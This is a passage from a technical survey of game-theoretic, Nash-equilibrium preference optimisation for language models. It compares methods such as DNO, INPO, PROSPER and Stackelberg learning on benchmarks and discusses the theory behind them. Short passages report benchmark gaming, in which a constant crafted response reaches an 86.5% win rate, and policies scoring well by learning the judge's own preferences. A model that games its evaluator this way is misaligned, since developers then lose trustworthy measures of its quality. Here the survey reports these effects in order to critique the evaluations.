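Zhang and colleagues then tested the optimistic version of self-play, which they call ONPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, they report that it improved on the strongest baseline by 21.2% with a Mistral model and 9.9% with Llama 3 8B. These percentages are relative, so a 9.9% improvement on a win rate of 40% would raise it to about 44%.

The faster convergence rate probably does not explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues describe three rounds as typical, and after three rounds neither the old bound nor the new one is informative about a language model. ONPO also fits two policies to every batch of comparisons, one as the next starting point and one to generate the next answers. The additional optimisation on each batch could help by itself, and a baseline trained for twice as long on the same batch would test this.

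*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties by fine-tuning more than 120 Mistral models. Reverse KL, the usual penalty, mainly discourages the policy from writing texts that the reference policy would rarely write, and it improved the raw win rate. Forward KL discourages the policy from abandoning texts that the reference policy writes often, and it made answers shorter. Combining the two raised the length-controlled win rate to 35.4%, from 28.5% for SPPO without a penalty. If the researchers used the same benchmark to pick the best of so many models, its score is partly luck.

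Zhou and colleagues trained the extragradient method and the baselines for the same number of passes over the data, then compared the resulting policies with one another under the preference function that defined the game. The extragradient method won more of these comparisons than the baselines did. This test measures what the theory aims for more directly than a chatbot benchmark does, but it cannot reveal errors in the preference function.

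These methods have also been applied to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. The losses used for text require the probability of a whole output, which a diffusion model doesn't provide directly. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes earlier work that avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as a decision and applying DPO to the sequence. Some later methods train the current model to produce better images than its earlier checkpoints did, or use the checkpoints' images as the losing examples that people would otherwise have to label. Others have the model rank its own images. *Towards General Preference Alignment* builds on Nash learning to develop a fuller self-play framework for images.

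In the preference game, a judge compares the two images. Treating an old checkpoint's image as the loser by default skips that comparison, so the model trains on a wrong preference label whenever the older image is better. Tsai and colleagues tested the corresponding rule for text, in which a teacher's answer automatically wins, and it performed poorly.

### An independent test of Direct Nash Optimization

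Tsai and colleagues varied the parts of their DNO reimplementation one at a time. They ran the experiments in 2024 and published them in 2026, so the models are old, but no other study examines any of these methods in as much detail.

GPT-4o, the teacher in these runs, also judged the final test, which compared models with GPT-4o itself and an older GPT-4 from June 2023. The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were as follows.

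| Model | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | Length-controlled, against older GPT-4 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 35.5% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 37.6% | 66.4% | 2,173 |
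| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4% | 39.9% | 55.2% | 1,873 |

After three rounds of DNO, the small model scored higher than a model almost nine times its size. It had 388 wins, 416 losses and one tie against GPT-4o. DNO's advantage over ordinary DPO was 8.3 points against GPT-4o but only 3.8 against the older GPT-4. In the GPT-4 comparison, a single run of DPO on old data also beat the first two rounds of DNO.

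The weaker Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 improved from 6.8% to 18.4% against GPT-4o, but its answers became more than five times longer, averaging 7,506 characters. This happened even though GPT-4o had instructions to reward concise answers when scoring.

Tsai and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the procedure, using a separate set of Llama runs. All scores are against GPT-4o.

| Variant | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length |
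|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, five samples per prompt | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| One sample per prompt | 44.9% | 39.7% | 3,251 |
| No teacher's answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always counted as the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs reused from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

In the variant with one sample per prompt, the model's answer is compared only with GPT-4o's, so the model never plays against itself. This variant trained on 6,733 pairs instead of 68,524, and its length-controlled score was slightly higher than that of the full procedure. In game terms, it learns to beat a fixed opponent, and the test measures how often it beats that same opponent. Removing GPT-4o's answers, which leaves only comparisons between the model's own answers, lowered the score by about seven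 points. For this method, learning from a stronger model seems to matter more than self-play.

The raw win rates vary much less than the length-adjusted ones, and three of the reduced variants score within a percentage point of the full procedure or above it. The full procedure's advantage over those variants therefore comes mostly from the adjustment for length. The adjustment raised the full procedure's score by two points, although one would expect it to lower the score because the full procedure wrote the longest answers. Tsai and colleagues had not checked whether the adjustment works for answers this long. The variant without reused pairs also began from a different checkpoint. Compared with a run from the same checkpoint, it scored 9.9 points lower after adjustment and 3.5 points lower before.

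Implementation details had effects of similar size. A separate set of runs varied the minimum gap between the scores in a pair, using different scripts and a limit on training steps. The run with the standard gap of two points scored 37.7%, about six percentage points below the full procedure in the table. Raising the gap from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 but barely changed the score, which went from 36.6% to 38.1%. Switching between two learning rates changed win rates against the older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 percentage points. Each result comes from one training run, so Tsai and colleagues treat differences of a few percentage points as only suggestive.

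### Comparison with DPO on fresh answers

A game method should be compared with online or iterative DPO, which also generates new answers as the policy changes but is not designed to reach an equilibrium. The comparison is fair only if both methods have been tuned and use the same starting model, prompts and judge.

INPO's experiment comes closest, and the game method won it by 14.1 points with the preference model. Tsai and colleagues also ran online DPO, which scored 29.9% against DNO's 45.3%. But online DPO finished below the starting model, as did SPPO at 31.3%. Tsai and colleagues tuned both only by choosing between two learning rates, and they draw no conclusion about either. SPPO doubled the starting model's score when Zhang and colleagues ran it, so a baseline's failure can reflect its tuning more than the method.

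Tsai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both classify the practical version of DNO as an iterative form of DPO. Its success is therefore evidence for iterating with a good judge and a strong teacher, but not evidence that aiming for the equilibrium helps.

Other work suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on newly generated answers. Yunhao Tang and colleagues found in 2024 that data quality and coverage could not fully explain why online training outperformed offline training, and pointed to sampling from the current policy as the important factor. Lanchantin and colleagues reported in 2025 that updating the sampling model only every few steps worked about as well as updating it continuously, and much better than training on a fixed dataset.

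Methods that don't use a game can also score highly on AlpacaEval. SimPO, a variant of DPO that assumes transitive preferences, raised Llama 3 8B Instruct to 44.7% on the public leaderboard, compared with 34.4% for the 70-billion-parameter version. INPO's 42.6% came from a weaker starting model, so the two scores aren't a fair comparison of the methods.

### Whether cyclic preferences explain the gains

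The usual argument for game methods is that they can handle preferences that form cycles. INPO's experiment partly tests this, because it used a reward model to judge answers, and a reward model's preferences cannot form a cycle. The highest-scoring answer is therefore the best choice for both INPO and iterative DPO, apart from the penalties. INPO still beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard, so its advantage must come from how it trains. The squared loss is a plausible reason, since it gives each update a finite target, while DPO keeps raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's.

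If cycles are important, switching to the preference model, which can represent them, should help INPO more than DPO. It did on AlpacaEval, where INPO gained 5.0 points and DPO gained 0.2, but on Arena-Hard DPO gained 5.4 points and INPO only 3.1. A simpler explanation for the improvement in both methods is that the preference model is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that it is more accurate on a standard test of such models.

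The gains Nan and colleagues reported for ENPO also came from a reward model's comparisons. Tsai and colleagues did not test cyclic preferences. On present evidence, most of the measured improvement does not depend on preferences being cyclic. The experiments that do show an advantage from handling cyclic preferences, such as Swamy and colleagues' simulated robot and COMAL's three-output test, used preferences the researchers had designed to be cyclic.

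A direct test on text would be to find prompts where repeated comparisons show a stable cycle of preferences among good answers, then train both kinds of method on them. The game method should lose less often to the opponent that beats it most often, though its average benchmark score might not change.

### Benchmarks do not measure exploitability

AlpacaEval measures how often a policy beats one particular opponent, and that win rate can be a poor indicator of how exploitable the policy is. In the three-output example, suppose the benchmark's opponent always plays A. The equilibrium policy wins half its comparisons, while a policy that always plays C wins 70%. The C policy would score higher on the benchmark, even though B beats C 80% of the time.

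In the INPO paper, Zhang and colleagues define a measure equivalent to exploitability and prove bounds on it, but they report benchmark scores in their main experiments. Tsai and colleagues likewise report win rates against two fixed opponents.

In the full set of pairwise results from Munos and colleagues, each policy faced 13 others. Any opponent's expected payoff against a policy is a lower bound on that policy's exploitability. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the self-play policy's exploitability is at least 0.18, since Nash-MD with a weight of 0.125 beat it 59.2% of the time. The bound is 0.20 for the RLHF policy and 0.70 for the policy trained only against the starting model. No other policy beat that version of Nash-MD, so these results give no bound above zero for it. However, none of its opponents was trained to beat it, and a policy that was might succeed.

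These results also contain almost no sign of cycles between policies. The only cycles involve four policies (RLHF, self-play, Nash-MD with a weight of 0.5 and a version of Nash-EMA) whose win rates against one another are all within 1.2 points of 50%, less than the margin of error. The other policies fall into a consistent order. A single score per policy would therefore have ranked these policies almost as well as the full table. However, averaging over many prompts can hide cycles on individual prompts, so these results are only weak evidence about whether the preferences themselves are cyclic.

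A model trained to beat the finished policy, like the exploiters in AlphaStar's league, would give a better estimate, provided that a judge not used in training confirmed its wins.

### When the judge also teaches

A policy can score well because it has learned the test judge's preferences. This risk was highest in the DNO experiments. In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o wrote the winning answer in 23% to 67% of each round's training pairs, and it also judged the test. Dawei Li and colleagues measured how far judges favour models trained on related data. Their score for this effect averaged about 24% when the judge had also generated the data, compared with 3% to 9% when the judge and the data generator only belonged to the same model family. Those figures come from other settings, so they can't simply be subtracted from DNO's gains.

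Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the scorer to see how much of the improvement would remain. With Llama 3.1 70B scoring the candidates, the Llama model gained 8.4 points against GPT-4o instead of 13.6. With Mistral Large, the Mistral model kept 82% of its gain. An expensive proprietary scorer is therefore not essential. But GPT-4o still judged the test, and they had no record of which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs. Llama's gain may have been 5.2 points smaller because GPT-4o scores more accurately or because it gives higher scores to answers like its own.

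The scores during training are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o's average score for its own answers fell from 4.86 to 4.26 out of 6 over the three rounds with Llama, although it had written those answers in advance. The later prompts may have been harder, or GPT-4o may have given its own answers lower scores as the competing ones improved. Llama's answers had the higher average by the third round, but this does not show that they were better by any outside standard.

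INPO's results are less exposed to this problem, because an open Llama-based model supplied the comparisons and GPT-4 Turbo judged the test. The benchmark can still be manipulated, however. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed in 2025 that a program that gave the same specially written response to every instruction could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. A high win rate therefore doesn't prove that a model's answers are good, though this finding doesn't mean that any of the trained models exploit the benchmark this way.

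None of these tests used people as the final judges. Munos and colleagues say human evaluation would be ideal, but they used PaLM 2 as a substitute. Tsai and colleagues list the lack of human comparisons as a limitation of their study.

### Use in released models

Researchers in industry wrote several of these papers. Most of Munos's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, several INPO co-authors worked at Tencent, and Tsai and colleagues worked at Synopsys, which makes chip-design software. Hugging Face's open-source training library, TRL, includes Nash-MD, so developers can try the method without implementing it themselves.

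There is much less evidence that companies use these methods for their products. Tsai and colleagues discuss most of the main methods and name no commercial model trained with any of them. Zhang and colleagues mention two deployed models, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's Claude, but as examples of RLHF. The leading laboratories publish few details of how they train their models, so this is weak evidence about what they actually do.

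The closest documented practice is the repeated DPO described in Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3. In each of several rounds, people compared answers from recent versions of the model, and Meta then applied DPO. This resembles practical DNO with human judges and no teacher, but Meta did not present it as a search for an equilibrium.

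## Several criteria, sequential moves and more than two players

The proofs so far assume two players who submit their outputs without seeing each other's, and a single payoff that one player gains and the other loses. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions to handle longer tasks or more varied users, but each change weakens part of the theory.

### Judging a policy on its worst criterion

Suppose a self-driving car can drive comfortably (A) or fast (B). 80% of people prefer A on comfort, which gives A a payoff of 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6 against B, and 80% prefer B on speed. If the policy plays A with probability p and the opponent plays it with probability q, the policy's payoff is 0.6(p - q) on comfort and -0.6(p - q) on speed. Its payoff on the worse criterion is therefore -0.6|p - q|.

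A policy that has to commit first does best with p = 1/2, which limits its loss on the worst criterion to 0.3, a win rate of 35%. A policy that moves second can copy the opponent and break even. With a single criterion, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the order of moves makes no difference. David Blackwell showed in 1956 that the theorem fails when payoffs have several components.

The proof that one learner is enough also fails, because it assumes that both players have the same task. Here the learner tries to raise its score on its worst criterion, while the opponent only has to win on one criterion of its choice. In the example, any departure from the opponent's policy lowers the learner's worst score, so every policy is a best reply to itself. Self-play could therefore stop at any policy, even always playing A, which loses to B by 0.6 on speed.

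A developer could avoid the problem by fixing a weight for each criterion and playing the ordinary game on the weighted average, but the result then depends on the weights. The equilibrium policy always plays A if comfort has slightly more weight, and always plays B if speed does. With equal weights, all payoffs are zero and every policy is an equilibrium.

*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) proposed a different target, the Blackwell winner. The developer specifies a set of acceptable combinations of win rates, and the Blackwell winner is the policy whose win rates stay as close as possible to that set against the worst opponent. One example set in the paper requires at least 40% on both comfort and speed, which the even mixture of A and B misses by 5 points. Another requires more than 30% on each and a total of at least 90%, which the mixture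 achieves. With one criterion and a target of at least 50%, the Blackwell winner is the ordinary equilibrium policy.

When the list of outputs is short and the target set is convex, finding the Blackwell winner is a convex optimisation problem, so it can be solved even though the minimax theorem fails. The number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows roughly as d²k/ε², where d is the number of outputs and k the number of criteria. For ten outputs, five criteria and an error of 0.05, that is about 200,000 comparisons, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

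Bhatia and colleagues also ran a user study with simulated self-driving policies, in which people preferred the Blackwell winner overall to the ordinary equilibrium policy. This can happen because the guarantee that no policy beats an equilibrium policy more than half the time assumes that the preference for a mixture is the average of the preferences for its parts, which may not hold. In the paper's illustration, 60% of people prefer A to B, so an even mixture would lose to A 55% of the time under that assumption, but a majority prefers the mixture to both. The paper's explanation is that the mixture does acceptably on both criteria. The averaging assumption is safer for a chatbot whose judge sees one answer from each policy, because the judge then never evaluates a mixture as a whole.

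### PROSPER

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues adapted the Blackwell winner to language models, where each prompt can have its own checklist of criteria. Their method, PROSPER, penalises the opponent for moving away from the reference policy μ. Against a fixed policy π and on a fixed criterion k, the opponent's best reply then has a formula:

π′(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(-P_k(π ≻ y)/τ),

where P_k(π ≻ y) is the probability that π beats y on criterion k and τ is the strength of the penalty. In the driving example with an equal reference policy and p = 1/2, the opponent that attacks on comfort plays A 95% of the time with τ = 0.1 and 57% with τ = 1.

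Substituting the formula back gives the value of π on criterion k, including the penalty:

V_k(π) = -τ ln Σ μ(y) exp(-P_k(π ≻ y)/τ).

The learner maximises the smallest V_k for each prompt. Checking the criteria one at a time is enough, because an opponent could never do better by mixing them. The smallest V_k is a concave function of the policy, so a single learner can maximise it directly. The order of moves still matters, but the learner always moves first and the formula gives the opponent's reply, so there is no need to train an opponent.

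In each round, the developer samples answers from the current and reference policies, estimates the worst criterion for each prompt, and rewards answers that do well on it. This reward gives more weight to reference answers that beat the policy. The developer then updates the policy using a squared loss like those used for two-player methods.

Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies from T rounds of training has a value within about 1/√T + √(Kε) of the best. The error in fitting the squared loss is ε, and K is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the target policy to its probability under the reference policy. If K is 1,000, an error of only 0.0001 adds about 0.32 to the bound, which is large for a win rate. The theorem does not identify which policy is good, and a policy with a near-best value may still do badly against opponents far from the reference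 policy.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models, with Qwen3-14B as the training judge and GPT-5-mini as the test judge. RLCF, the main baseline, combines separate checklist scores using weights chosen by a language model. The next two rows show results for PROSPER with one part removed in each. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

| Method | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval, 7B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval, 3B |
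|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 12.8% |
| RLCF | 42.5% | 17.2% | 22.8% | 11.6% |
| One verdict on the whole checklist | 44.2% | 38.2% | 22.9% | 7.4% |
| Reference policy as fixed opponent | 47.6% | 33.6% | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| PROSPER | 49.2% | 37.6% | 26.0% | 20.9% |

Most of the gain remains when the opponent is fixed and the learner just maximises its worst win rate against the reference policy. The adaptive opponent adds 1.6 and 0.9 points on Arena-Hard, less than the sampling error for 500 questions. Separate criteria help the smaller model a great deal, but with the larger model a single verdict does slightly better on AlpacaEval. RLCF's original checkpoint scored 28.1% on AlpacaEval, well above the reimplementation in the table.

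The minimum also treats all checklist items as equally important. A policy that fails on a trivial item gets the same low value as one that fails on a vital item, and training then concentrates on the trivial item.

### A second player who sees the answer

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026), the two players move in sequence. The Leader writes an answer, the Follower reads it and writes another, and the judge compares the two. The method is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm commits before its rival.

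The Follower has nearly the same role as the critic in Christiano's earlier scheme, except that the Follower's answer can also go to the user as an improved version. Pásztor and colleagues use one network as both Leader and Follower, and prompt it to improve the previous answer when it plays the Follower.

The sequential game is easier to solve. In the first version of the paper, Pásztor and colleagues derive formulas for both players' strategies when each has a KL penalty. The Follower's best reply to an answer does not depend on how often the Leader writes that answer. Each answer therefore has a fixed score, its chance of beating the Follower's reply. The Leader's problem becomes ordinary RLHF with that score as the reward. The solution is unique for any preferences, including cyclic ones.

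Without penalties, the Leader has no reason to randomize. It can always give the answer whose worst defeat is smallest, which is B in the three-output example. This may suit a developer who wants consistent answers, but the policy is no longer guaranteed to stay inside the Smith set. Suppose that A, B and C form a cycle in which each loses to another 70% of the time, while D loses to all three 55% of the time. The Leader always plays D, although every other answer beats it, whereas the equilibrium policy of the simultaneous game never plays D. The Leader's answer can therefore be a poor one to show a user without the Follower's revision.

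The Follower is most useful when a user can ask for another answer. Pásztor and colleagues consider three equally common types of user whose combined rankings form a cycle. Two independent samples from the equilibrium policy include a user's favourite answer 56% of the time, and three include it 70% of the time. If the Leader writes the first answer and the Follower revises it repeatedly, two answers include the favourite 67% of the time and three always do, because each revision moves one step round the cycle. But if one answer beats all the others, the ideal Follower repeats it, so a user in the minority gains nothing from asking again.

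The training algorithm takes gradient steps for both players, with larger steps for the Follower so it can keep up with the Leader. The known guarantee covers only the average of the policies, and proving one for the last policy is an open problem. Like the guarantees for the two-player methods, it assumes that policies are tables of probabilities.

In an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the Leader tied with Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The Follower beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time and the Leader's own answers 60.5% of the time. It also improved answers from models it had not trained with. Its revisions of Nash-MD's answers won 60.0% of comparisons, while Nash-MD's revisions of its own answers won only 49.3%, so prompting for an improvement was not enough. These win rates come from the preference model used in training, so they don't show whether people would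 prefer the revisions.

A larger experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, an open model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. The DPO model in the table started from the same checkpoint but was trained on stronger models' answers and judgements. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | IFEval |
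|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |

The Follower has the highest length-controlled score, but DPO has the highest raw and IFEval scores. The Follower's revisions break checkable instructions more often than the Leader's answers do. Training did not cause this, because the starting model scored only 59.9% when asked to revise. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer context may be responsible.

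### Conversations as games

A judge who compares single replies can favour behaviour that makes the whole conversation worse. For example, a tutor that starts with a question may lose to one that gives the answer immediately when the judge compares only their first replies, but win when the judge compares whole lessons.

Researchers model training on multi-turn conversations as a Markov game, in which the players act repeatedly and each action affects the situation they face next. Each player holds its own conversation with a copy of the user, starting from the same prompt. The state of the game is the pair of unfinished conversations, although each player sees only its own. The user's replies are chance events, like dealt cards in poker.

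The earlier argument for splitting regret over decision points still holds here, as long as users respond the same way throughout training. However, estimating the payoff of a single message requires finishing the conversation.

Shani and colleagues (2024) study preferences between complete conversations. They prove that a mirror-descent algorithm with a KL penalty converges to the regularised equilibrium for tabular policies. They also train a language model to teach a simulated student, and it outperforms RLHF baselines. In a second environment, which has explicit rewards, learning from comparisons alone does as well as learning from the rewards.

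*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) instead has each player seek a high win rate across all the steps of the conversation. It uses an optimistic update and proves that about 1/ε policy updates are enough to reach an approximate equilibrium with error ε. Judging every step gives the learner more frequent feedback, but the total can differ from a judgement of the whole conversation. If the tutor's opening question loses by 0.2 and its later explanation wins by 0.1, the tutor scores lower than its rival overall, even if the judge would prefer the tutor's complete lesson.

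### More than two players

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, by Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), trains a policy against several others at once to represent more varied preferences. The game is symmetric, so all players use the same policy at equilibrium.

The extra players probably do not change the target. The paper's update rewards an output for its average win rate against the other players. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, point out that the ordinary two-player equilibrium policy is then also an equilibrium of the larger game, because if everyone else plays it, a player who deviates still wins at most half the time on average.

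The practical version uses recent checkpoints as the other players, which resembles training against a league, but both answers in each comparison come from the current policy. The loss uses the checkpoints only to measure the learner's changes relative to them, as INPO does with its reference policy. By the argument given earlier for INPO, the verdicts estimate win rates against the current policy and contain no information about how an answer would do against the older ones.

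Starting from Gemma 2 9B, the method scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 56.1% for INPO and 54.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 52.3%, compared with 48.0% for INPO and 45.6% for DPO. Its lead over INPO is within sampling error on AlpacaEval and about twice the standard error on Arena-Hard. A reward model supplied the training preferences, so they contained no cycles, and the results can't support the claim that using more players handles cyclic preferences better. GPT-5 scored 41.4% on the same Arena-Hard test, below the Gemma model before this training, which suggests that the test is a poor measure of general ability.

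### Several answers for each user

Adding players changes the target if the payoff depends on beating all of them at once. Cai and Zheng consider a model that shows each user k answers and lets the user pick a favourite. They ask how often that favourite would beat a single answer from any rival.

The ordinary equilibrium policy can work badly for generating these answers. If 60% of users want X and 40% want Y, it always writes X, so a rival that writes Y wins 40% of the time however many samples the user sees. When the majority is close to 50%, extra samples hardly improve the guarantee.

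Cai and Zheng instead use a game with k + 1 players, in which each player submits one answer and the user's favourite wins. The game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, and each then wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. Since no player can gain by deviating, any rival facing k samples from this policy also wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The user's favourite among the k samples therefore beats the rival's answer at least k/(k + 1) of the time, and they prove that no method can guarantee more in general.

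In the example with X and Y, if identical answers share a win equally, the equilibrium policy changes with k as follows.

| Answers shown | Probability of writing X | Chance that at least one answer is Y | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 36% | 66.7% |
| 9 | about 60% | about 99% | 90% |

The more answers the user sees, the closer the policy comes to the shares in the population. The minority then gets answers that the two-player equilibrium leaves out, but a single answer from the policy is slightly worse. If the policy for nine answers shows only one, a rival that always writes X beats it 54% of the time.

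The proof assumes that each user's preferences are consistent, so each user has a favourite in any set. It allows the population's preferences to be cyclic, but it would not cover people like the 17 students in May's experiment whose individual preferences were cyclic.

Learning the equilibrium is also harder with more than two players, because low regret no longer guarantees that self-play approaches an equilibrium. Cai and Zheng prove that if gradient ascent converges, it converges to a symmetric equilibrium, which is essentially Christiano's original claim with the same condition. They also give a finite-time guarantee for learners that store their past policies. For a related problem, in which the rival also draws its answers independently from one policy, they find a two-player zero-sum formulation in which the last policy converges.

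### Players who avoid bad outcomes

In an ordinary expected payoff, good results can offset very bad ones. Suppose output x wins by 0.5 against 90% of the opponent's answers and loses by 1 against the other 10%, while y wins by 0.3 against all of them. Output x has the higher average, 0.35 to 0.30. A player who looks only at the worst tenth of comparisons chooses y, because x scores -1 there.

The risk-sensitive games of Horwitz and colleagues let players weigh outcomes in this way, so the games are no longer zero-sum. Suppose both players mix rock, paper and scissors equally, so that each move is equally likely to win, tie or lose. If both count only the worst third of their outcomes, both score -1. The earlier proofs for self-play rely on a policy's payoff against itself being zero, which is no longer true here.

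The KL penalty needed to restore a single equilibrium grows with the players' sensitivity to risk, so more cautious players must also stay closer to the reference policy. One comparison gives an unbiased estimate of an average payoff, but estimates of a cautious player's objective are biased because a few comparisons usually miss the rare defeats that matter most to that player. Training on samples is therefore guaranteed only to get near the equilibrium.
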